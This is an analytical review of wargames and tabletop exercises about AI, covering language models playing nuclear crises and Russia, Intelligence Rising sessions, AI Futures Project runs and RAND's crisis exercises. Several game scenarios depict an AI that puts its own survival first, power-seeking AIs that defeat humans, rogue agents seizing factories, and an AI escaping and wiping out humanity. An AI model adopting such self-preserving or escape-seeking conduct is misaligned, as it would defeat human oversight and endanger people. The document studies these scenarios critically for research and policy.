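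Panda and Reddie don't object to studying models this way, but they do object to calling it wargaming, which they regard as a method for studying human judgement under pressure. A game played by language models produces data about language models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that professional wargames investigate how people reach decisions more than who wins, and that models lack personal grudges and human forgetfulness.

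Payne agrees with part of this. In an article for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes, but that models are starting to advise human strategists and will soon play a part in lower-level combat decisions. Studying those uses requires data about language models. But the paper also proposes using simulations to study crises in general, because models could play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people, and it tests several theories of international relations against the models' play. The criticism is justified for this second use, because Payne says such a tool needs calibration against human reasoning and the study had no human players.

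Few studies directly compare language models with human experts. Payne cites one from 2024 that gave a US–China crisis to both national security experts and language models. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected them. Those models are several generations old, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-5.2 or its successors behave like experts.

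### The model, the prompt or the rules

Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why models presumably trained on much of the same published strategy differ so much. In the same scenario about holding an alliance together, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going above 125, while Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns.

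League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose that the game's objectives matter more than the model's disposition. They ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models wrote their moves freely. There were three versions:

- Both sides set their own goals. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations.
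- Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons. The two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. This version led to nuclear use.

The contrast suggests that a sentence in the prompt can matter more than a change in the military balance. But each version had only a few runs, which League and Dawson say aren't enough to decide between the two explanations. Payne's game also differed from theirs in at least two ways, by giving its models a stated goal and a menu of actions. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. A menu that lists 10 kinds of nuclear action might suggest nuclear use to a model that would not have thought of it. League and Dawson also overstate the conflict with earlier work when they say that the literature predicts near-universal nuclear use, because Rivera and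 colleagues found nuclear use only in rare cases.

An experiment could separate these causes by testing every combination of them. Three models, with goals either given or left open and moves either listed or free, would make 12 versions. Running each version 30 times would take 360 games, which is far beyond most exercises with people but practical with models. League and Dawson call for large, controlled experiments of this general kind.

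If escalation comes mostly from the model, choosing a different one would help a government reduce the risk. But if it comes from the objective the model is given, an official who asks for a plan to win a dispute could get dangerous advice from any model.

### An AI playing Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which George Mason University's National Security Institute tested a language model against human players. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played their own governments. ChatGPT 4.0, which is older than any model Payne used, played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort.

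The game lasted five turns. NATO's players had 30 minutes per turn to agree on a response by majority. The model's prompt gave weights to Russian institutions and priorities, and penalized escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the model's moves only for obvious mistakes. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged how realistic the game had been.

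They found the model's moves coherent and hard to deal with. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged video footage and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

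The reviewers also identified several failures:

- The model was too rational. It made no nuclear threats and never acted out of pride or anger, which the experts thought unlike the Kremlin.
- It increased the pressure step by step, sometimes with little regard to what NATO did.
- Its aims were unclear. At one point it proposed a UN environmental conference with no apparent connection to a Russian goal.
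- It gave short justifications but didn't explain why it had rejected other options.
- It made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it based a "safety zone" on a treaty that provides for no such thing. The Latvian attaché noticed the second error during the game.

Payne's models seemed too ready to use nuclear weapons, whereas this one seemed too restrained. The instructions may explain the difference more than the models do, since this prompt penalised escalation and Payne's scoring rewarded it. Wolfe also attributes much of the model's excessive rationality to the prompt, which described Russia's institutions but not how its leader makes decisions.

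The exercise gives little evidence of whether the model predicts Russian behaviour. The experts judged how plausible the moves were, knew that a machine had written them, and had no human team playing Russia for comparison. A fairer test would mix the model's moves with moves by human specialists and hide who wrote which, though experts could still find a move plausible that Russia would not make.

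### When a model also judges the outcome

In Payne's simulation, anyone can read the code that turns actions into results. When players write their moves as free text, a person or a language model has to interpret them. Suppose Red writes that it will quietly jam Blue's radar. If a language model rules that Blue notices and takes the jamming for the start of an attack, Blue may strike first. The record would then show escalation between the players, even though the ruling caused it.

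Riedl and Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, see this as a central danger of such games, because a model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what then becomes real in the simulation. They name five ways in which these games can fail. The exercises above suggest what each could look like:

- Decision laundering: people present their own choice as a finding of the simulation. An official could tell Red to win, get a nuclear war and report that "the AI predicts" one.
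- Adjudication opacity: nobody can tell why a move succeeded or failed. A model can give reasons for its ruling, but they may not be what produced it.
- Role collapse: the model stops acting like the party it represents. The experts' complaint that the simulated Russia behaved like a rational bureaucracy comes close to this.
- Escalation through adjudication: the rulings drive the conflict upwards, as in the radar example. Payne's program did something similar when accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into strategic war.
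- Failure of strategic imagination: the model misses moves that a person would consider. In the Arctic game, it never tried a private message between heads of state.

Researchers could check a simulation's result by giving the same set of moves to several human and AI adjudicators. If their rulings lead to different outcomes, the result depends more on the adjudicator than on the players.

Riedl and Matlin oppose wargames that use language models to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response unless there is an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Until one exists, they would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. They also argue that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings.

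*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on how deployment rules affect groups of AI agents, includes a template for such a case with five parts. Applied to the border dispute, it might look like this:

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Officials choose a riskier plan because of how a simulated rival behaved |
| Claim | The rival's behaviour does not depend on small changes to its instructions |
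| Evidence | Many runs with different wordings, models and adjudicators |
| Defeaters (findings that would undermine the claim) | Nuclear use depends on whether Red is given an objective |
| Monitoring | New tests after any change to the model, prompt or rules |

League and Dawson's few runs already point to that defeater, so the claim would probably fail. Under the template, the organisers could reuse the testing procedure for a new game, but they would have to repeat the tests each time because a case for one game would not carry over to another.

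Riedl and Matlin's demand, taken literally, would also cover uses that Panda and Reddie recommend, such as having models write scenarios, help human adjudicators and analyse notes after a game. Panda and Reddie say none of these uses requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement. Their claim is convincing for analysing notes but less so for adjudication, because deciding whether an unusual move is plausible often means predicting how people would react to it.

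The demand also sets a higher standard than most human wargames meet. League and Dawson say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed did not properly measure statistical significance, account for bias or run enough control games. Models may still warrant stricter treatment. Human adjudicators make different mistakes from one another, and players can argue with them, whereas a single model could repeat the same mistake in thousands of runs and make it look like a robust result.

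## Role-play games about an AI race

The best-documented role-play about AI is Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began and later developed with colleagues. The designers want players to explore possible futures and also to become more aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

### How a session works

A session usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. Each round represents two years, and a session often covers 10 to 14. Players typically form four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, and one technology company from each country.

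Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: soft (influence), hard (military) and cyber. It also has AI "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate, together or in private.
2. Each team divides its talent among research projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which. Some of the projects are safety research.
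3. Each team writes up to two policy actions in its own words, such as a treaty, an export ban or a cyberattack.
4. A team can keep its research or its policy actions secret from the others.
5. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, often with dice, and describes the new state of the world.

New AI products cause problems, such as unemployment, that lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them. Dice decide a US election every two rounds. A team that builds the most advanced kind of AI must also roll dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

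### A treaty that fell apart

The facilitator and three of the players wrote up one online game in detail. Two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Tencent (a Chinese company) and Alphabet (Google's parent company).

China's player began by secretly building up cyber power. Under the rules at the time, a team could win outright by staying three points ahead of every other team in one kind of power for a round. The US players proposed a treaty under which each government would stop its own company from making AI more capable, and all safety research would be public. The talks took six years of game time. China's player copied out the final draft, but the copy lacked a clause in which China gave up hacking, and the US player signed it without noticing.

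The treaty didn't bind companies that nobody was playing, so AI kept advancing. When the US players saw that China was about to win through cyber power, they agreed to let Alphabet develop cyber weapons in breach of the treaty. Alphabet's player went further and openly started research that would lead to AGI. The US team couldn't intervene because it had already used both its actions for the round.

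China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. China still came out ahead because of its cyber power. It spent years on safety checks before rolling a ten-sided die for its own advanced AI. The AI turned out to be safe, and China used it to impose communist rule on the world.

Two of the facilitator's decisions affected this outcome. China's player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator said, in a private call, that other countries would condone military force. The facilitator also didn't roll dice to decide whether Alphabet could keep its AGI project secret, though a lucky roll might have prevented the war. The facilitator wrote afterwards that there should have been a roll, but that the move had come as a surprise.

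The outcome also depended on who played China. That player had played before and asked for the role, expecting the others to be cooperative and hoping to teach them to be careful with ruthless partners. The game is therefore much better evidence of what one determined player can do to a trusting group than of what China would do.

### What three facilitators remember from 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, looked for patterns across 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They relied on the experiences of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the study, rather than on logs of the players' moves. The facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of the games. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, gave them these forms as a reminder, asked each for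 a list of observations and led a session in which they grouped the observations into themes. The three facilitators had been comparing notes for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

When all research was public, the companies in these games almost always competed to advance as fast as possible. No team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI delayed because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Ignorance is unlikely to explain this, since in at least 25 of the games more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But in the online game described above, China spent years on safety checks before full deployment. If that game was one of the 43, it seems to be an exception that the facilitators forgot or classified differently.

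Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare, and usually at least one party broke them. The procedure may have encouraged these violations. After the teams agreed on a treaty, the facilitator could ask each of them in secret whether it would comply or try to defect, which may have suggested cheating to some players who might not otherwise have considered it.

Cybersecurity often decided who won. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and a theft in the last round could wipe out a lead built up over the whole game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying advanced AI.

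Other crises came from outside the labs. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it. Elections also upset agreements. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the facilitators, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables. That depends on how players portray each president, and according to the study, even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

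Some of the patterns follow from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built it so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments usually reacted too late. They also report that nationalising AI companies often gave China an advantage. But when the US team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators required extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. This may be realistic, but it reflects the facilitators' view of American politics, which the games did not test.

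The study acknowledges many of its limits. It describes Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching tool. The game gives start-ups only a minor role, although they have produced some of the most innovative AI. Players tended to be young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. That weakens the finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States did in the game. The facilitators had only informal impressions of whether playing changed people's beliefs.

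### A player for the AI itself

Teams in Intelligence Rising build advanced AI, while the tabletop exercise of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also has a player who acts as the AI. The exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The *AI 2027* website reports more than 30 runs, with players including researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

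In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round, at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* project ran the session.

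Before play began, Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's goals, which produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Because the goals are random, the other players can't assume that the AI is hostile and have to judge it by what it does. The AI they are racing to build may be working against them, a problem that the two-developer example leaves out.

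The organisers still decide which goals can be drawn and how likely each one is, so the random draw does not make the exercise neutral. Adler points out that a person can't think of everything a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might do. Somebody therefore has to judge how well a person's plan would work if a superintelligence carried it out.

### Two runs with opposite endings

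A participant in two runs of this exercise described how they ended. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributes this to the United States' stronger bargaining position. If talks fail, the United States can still expect to win the race, though it risks losing control of its AI, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. China has little to offer a US government that doesn't fear AI. In the first run, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support China's counterproposal against the United States.

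This hypothesis is plausible, and a modeller could test it by giving the two sides different payoffs for failed talks. But the two runs are little evidence for it. If humans won half of all games whichever government was cautious, two runs would still end in exactly this way a quarter of the time. Eight runs would be much more informative. If humans won four of them, all four wins would occur with the same government being cautious only about 3% of the time by chance.

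The runs also differed in more than one way. China's instructions in the second run were to treat both American dominance and the risk of extinction as unacceptable, which made a deal harder. The AI's goals were drawn again for that run, and the new ones made it very power-seeking. One of the people involved thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal, so a bolder player might have produced a different ending. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

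### Players from outside AI policy

In September 2025, Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, ran an adapted version of the same exercise in Warsaw with 19 leaders of the animal movement. Over four rounds and three hours, participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. In the opening scenario, set in January 2029, China was introducing an AI system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

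The players raised problems that rarely come up in games about AI policy. The US government banned cultivated meat in the first round, which held back alternative proteins there for the rest of the game. Advocates campaigned against the Chinese system in Africa, but consumers cared more about cheap and reliable chicken. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the company had AGI and could replace them, and the government then ordered it to fire them. Some advocacy groups lost their tax-exempt status, while others received huge donations from newly rich AI employees.

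Despite this new material, the game moved towards war between the United States and China, as it had in the group's earlier run with an animal-welfare scenario. This may be because great-power rivalry really would push other concerns aside, or because the organisers had borrowed the structure of a game about an AI race. Sentient Futures says that next time it would focus more of the players' actions on animals. It could also start from a scenario without an AI race and see whether the players create one.

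Some of the organisers' lessons go further than one session can support, although they say that the game is not a prediction. One lesson is that building relationships with AI companies "proved essential" for keeping funding and legitimacy. This was true in the game, but partly because of events the organisers had planned, such as the arrival of AGI after the second round. The strike is more useful as a warning, because advocates who rely on sympathetic employees can ask what they would do if those employees became replaceable, however likely they think that is.

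### Invented moves and hidden assumptions

In the two-developer example, a player can choose only Safe or Unsafe. In the online game of Intelligence Rising, the US players found a third option, to sign a treaty and ignore a partner's violations of it. Animal advocates and AI employees formed a coalition that a model with only developers and regulators would not have included. In the second AI Futures run, it became important who physically controlled an AI company's computers and could write the AI's instructions. A modeller can add such moves to a game once somebody has thought of them, but can't find them by calculating an equilibrium.

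This freedom gives the facilitator more influence. Anyone who doubts that a lone Unsafe developer would get 5 can replace the number and recalculate the result. In a role-play, the facilitator often doesn't write the corresponding number down. Suppose a team deploys an advanced AI after finishing half of the safety research. One facilitator might call it safe on a roll of 4 or more on a ten-sided die, a 70% chance, and another only on 8 or more, a 30% chance. Over ten identical games, the first rule would lead to three disasters on average and the second to seven. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising did differ somewhat in how they judged the safety of advanced AI.

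Sometimes the outcome is decided without a dice roll. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a role-play in which the players shut down every server in the world after an AI went rogue, though it took them a few months to secure everything. They still lost, because most of them agreed at the end that a surviving copy would probably outwit everyone. Their judgement about superintelligence may have been right, but the game had not tested it.

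The organisers' general views also affect the rules. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. No team spent anything on safety research, even in a round when human-level AI was within reach. Gruetzemacher, the moderator, told them that a catastrophe was then only a matter of time and that they might stand a chance if they worked together. They kept racing. One team deployed an AI without knowing whether it was safe, and in the game it escaped and wiped out humanity.

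The players' decision to race against the moderator's advice is some evidence of how people behave under competition. The designers assumed that an unsafe AI would cause extinction rather than a damaging accident. According to TIME, they believe that very powerful AI is coming within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous. The AI Futures Project called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). These views may be correct, but a player persuaded by a session has not seen independent evidence for them.

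*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) recommends one safeguard, a discussion after the game in which all secret moves are revealed and players are asked which rulings they disagreed with. This helps only if the players' views differ from the facilitator's. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences where most people were already concerned about AI risk.

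### Logs, repeated runs and different facilitators

The easiest improvement would be to log every move, who suggested it, the odds the facilitator set and the result of each dice roll. Researchers could then count how often teams delayed deployment, and check whether a player or the facilitator first proposed a military attack, without relying on anyone's memory. If they disagreed with the odds of a final roll, they could recalculate the chance of disaster without running the game again.

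Repeated runs from the same starting position would help to separate the effects of the situation from those of individual players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one AI crisis scenario by researchers at the think tank RAND. The AI Futures Project's 30 or more runs could also help if the group published comparable logs and noted which rules had changed. Even if many runs gave consistent results, they wouldn't show that real leaders would act like the players. Testing that requires comparing the games with real decisions, as in the experiments on the accuracy of role-play that Avin and colleagues cite.

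It would also help to have facilitators with different beliefs run the same game. The three facilitators in the 43-game study are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their own professional networks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to design and run such games so that the results can be compared. One facilitator should be someone who expects AI to advance slowly or to be easy to control. If players still raced and broke their treaties in that person's games, facilitators' beliefs would be a less likely cause of the pattern. If players raced but the disasters stopped, the disasters in earlier games probably came from the facilitators' rulings.

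## Crisis exercises with government officials

Many exercises for government officials are simpler than Intelligence Rising, in which rival teams compete and the facilitator decides which moves succeed. In these simpler exercises, all the players are on the same side and have to agree on advice about a crisis. The think tank RAND has run a series of them about advanced AI. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play if each player's time is counted separately. The sessions last two hours, so each had about 13 players on average.

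### RAND's "Day After" method

Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president. They don't need to prepare. A session goes like this:

1. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and answers questions.
2. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, leads a discussion of aims, options and likely consequences.
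3. The group recommends a response to the president.
4. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the group goes through the same steps again.
5. The players look back at their first response. In some sessions, they also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several sessions and list the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, that players wished they had.

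RAND studies crises because it considers the effects of AGI too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance. It expects US policy to develop in response to particular incidents, so it wants officials to have plans ready for them.

RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the players' first recommendation doesn't change what happens next. The facilitator therefore doesn't have to decide outcomes, which avoids one weakness of Intelligence Rising. But it also means a session can't show whether a recommendation would have worked.

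### A cyberattack by an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents, which don't communicate, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

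In all four sessions, the players' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

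The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while also asking China for close cooperation. In a game tree, the players would be in a single information set, because they have to choose one response without knowing which attacker they face. But the players found some options that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

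Every group also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk. But the players didn't know which machines were in use, which were most vulnerable, or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Once the players learned about the AI agents, all four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted the government to set up a back channel with China before any crisis.

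Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Every group's plan relied on large-scale coordination, but players in only one group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks too. This problem could easily have gone unnoticed if the scenario had been run only once.

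Most of the players were not officials:

| Current or former role | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth session. Comparing the third and fourth sessions might hint at whether officials and analysts respond differently, but Smith and colleagues combine the results.

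### A race with China

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), six groups faced a race to build AGI. First, US intelligence reports the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company says it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Their disagreement resembles the dispute over whether the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a developer gains by racing even when its rival is careful, or a Stag Hunt, in which it does not.

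Players also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they meant different things by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players often suggested helping American companies through more investment and looser energy regulation, and sometimes even suggested giving them classified data.

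To choose between these options, the government would have to know whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company was telling the truth. The players wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. That seems sensible, since a company asking for public support has a reason to exaggerate.

When Girven wrote about the series, RAND had published only the Two Moonshots report. Reports on Robot Insurgency and another scenario, Cyber Surprise, were still to come.

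### A pandemic and mass unemployment

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. The scenario is about the misuse of AI to create biological weapons. In it, someone has accidentally released an AI-generated virus and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

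The players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI made existing biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely. They also had to decide whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. These questions are probably linked, because if AI mainly helps a few groups that were already dangerous, a government can try to watch those groups, but if it helps thousands of people, restricting the models looks more attractive. The players also debated what should trigger escalation, and how far to limit science and commerce for security.

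Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. They also wanted the government to monitor the spread of these weapons and do more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Disease surveillance would also help in a natural outbreak, so a government could justify paying for it without first deciding how likely this scenario is.

RAND's newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), covers 26 games about economic disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets.

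RAND built these games around the assumption that advanced AI causes profound economic disruption, so 100 games would have produced much the same warnings. The players could say what the government would lack if this disruption happened, but their agreement is no evidence that it will.

### Three European cabinets

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

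In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. This model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The government loses its influence because restricting FlowGPT no longer stops the criminals.

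The officials ran into several things they could not do:

- They couldn't say whether they were in a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold, and they spent time debating the question when they could have been responding.
- They couldn't decide which systems to protect first, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were to AI-enabled attacks.
- They couldn't check the model's risks independently and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, which might be biased.
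- They couldn't negotiate with other countries fast enough.

One proposed remedy was to use public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. The officials also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They thought specific advice for the people most at risk was more useful than a general alert or no warning.

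Shamir and colleagues present the three countries' results together, and the same issues dominated every session. Some of this similarity arose because the organisers gave every group the same story, including a state-backed developer, though it might also mean that the three governments have similar weaknesses. One session per country was too few to distinguish real national differences from the effects of who happened to attend. Several sessions in each country would allow a better comparison.

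### The US Army and the G7

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a looser exercise that the US Army held with executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027 has become a cyberwar against US military networks. The enemy's AI launches waves of attacks and adapts them arguably faster than human defenders can react. The participants discussed this scenario rather than simulating the conflict move by move. Each executive suggested how to respond, and then officers and officials asked questions.

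The exercise affected the Army's plans, though it produced no definitive answers. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, left with a list of 19 points, none of which was a product. The main one was that the Army has to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without human approval. It might accept more in wartime than in peacetime. The Army also plans to buy some of the AI tools suggested in the exercise and test them in two cyber defence units.

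The scenario assumed that human defenders were too slow, so the discussion was likely to favour more autonomy. The executives' companies may also sell the kind of tools they recommended. A second scenario, in which the Army's own AI agents shut down a vital network by mistake, would have tested the risks of more autonomy.

Finance ministers and central bankers are planning exercises too. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October 2026 that the G7, a group of large advanced economies, would hold tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models. The exercises will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial system, according to *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article based on Reuters' reporting. A Japanese official told Reuters that the governments would use the results to revise their crisis handbooks. Private banks may take part in some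 scenarios.

The G7's plan for tabletop exercises on AI risks is still vague. In the official communiqué, quoted in Radiocor's wire story *G7*, the ministers say only that they discussed how frontier AI affects cyber risks in finance and how to prepare together. Officials haven't set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

The G7 has experience with this kind of exercise. On 18 May 2026, its Cyber Expert Group finished a simulation of a large cyberattack across several member countries. According to the U.S. Treasury (2026), the group used it to test improvements identified in earlier simulations and workshops, and has adopted a long-term plan for more frequent exercises. Testing the improvements is useful because it can show whether they fixed the original problems.

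### Finding gaps, training people and predicting decisions

Someone could claim that exercises like these reveal gaps in what a government knows or has the authority to do, that they train the people who take part, or, most ambitiously, that they predict how leaders would behave in a real crisis. The published reports support the first claim fairly well, but they offer little evidence that the exercises train participants and almost none that they predict leaders' behavior.

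Many of the gaps are specific enough to check. If officials say that no agency has assessed how exposed power stations are to AI-enabled attacks, someone can ask the agencies. Until someone checks, a gap is only something participants believe. Most of the Robot Insurgency players, for example, were analysts, who might not know about secret government capabilities. RAND's notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implies, so some entries on the lists are RAND's own inferences.

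Inspections, where they are possible, give firmer evidence than exercises. Colliander reports that Sweden's financial regulator examined 50 financial companies and found weaknesses in their continuity, crisis and recovery plans. Exercises are more useful for problems that nobody has thought to inspect, such as how a government would restrain a company that it has promoted and funded. If the government lacks the legal authority to act, legislators have to provide it, so it may help if they play too. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise on Chinese cyberattacks that members of the US Congress played in July 2026.

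Officials very likely learn something from two hours of discussing an unfamiliar crisis, and Eubank says the Army's exercise taught him a good deal. But RAND's method only records what people say during the session and doesn't test their knowledge or decisions before and after. To measure the training effect, the organisers could take a list of willing officials, invite a random half to an exercise, and give everyone a different crisis six months later. If the trained half noticed more problems or agreed on a plan sooner, that would be good evidence that the exercise had taught them something useful.

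Girven rejects the third claim, writing that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". But the same essay describes the sessions as "a growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AGI policy", which suggests that they do show how officials would think. The sessions are poorly suited to showing this, because a player who recommends treating an attack as an act of war risks nothing. There is also no opponent to respond, whereas the Arctic exercise had one played by a language model. RAND also tells players to represent the interests of their assigned post without imitating anyone who has held it, so it isn't trying to reproduce the behaviour of a particular cabinet.

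### The organisers' answers to three objections

Four groups may have asked for the same capability because they all heard nearly the same story, with only small changes that RAND made between sessions to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues plan to look for needs that come up in several different scenarios, which is a good way to address this problem. One need that already does is for the government to be able to analyse AI systems itself. Players wanted this when they faced rogue agents, when a company said it had built AGI, and when criminals exploited FlowGPT. This is probably the best-supported finding in the series. However, RAND and its partners wrote all three scenarios, and in each one the government lacks information it badly needs about an AI system.

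The players are also a selected group. For Robot Insurgency, RAND started with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies with national security responsibilities, officials who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom other invitees or RAND's own experts recommended. These people may take AI crises more seriously than their colleagues do. Smith and colleagues say they wanted a broad range of backgrounds because nobody knows what an AGI crisis would involve. That is reasonable for collecting ideas, but it doesn't make the players representative, so the results can't show how many officials would favour cooperating with China.

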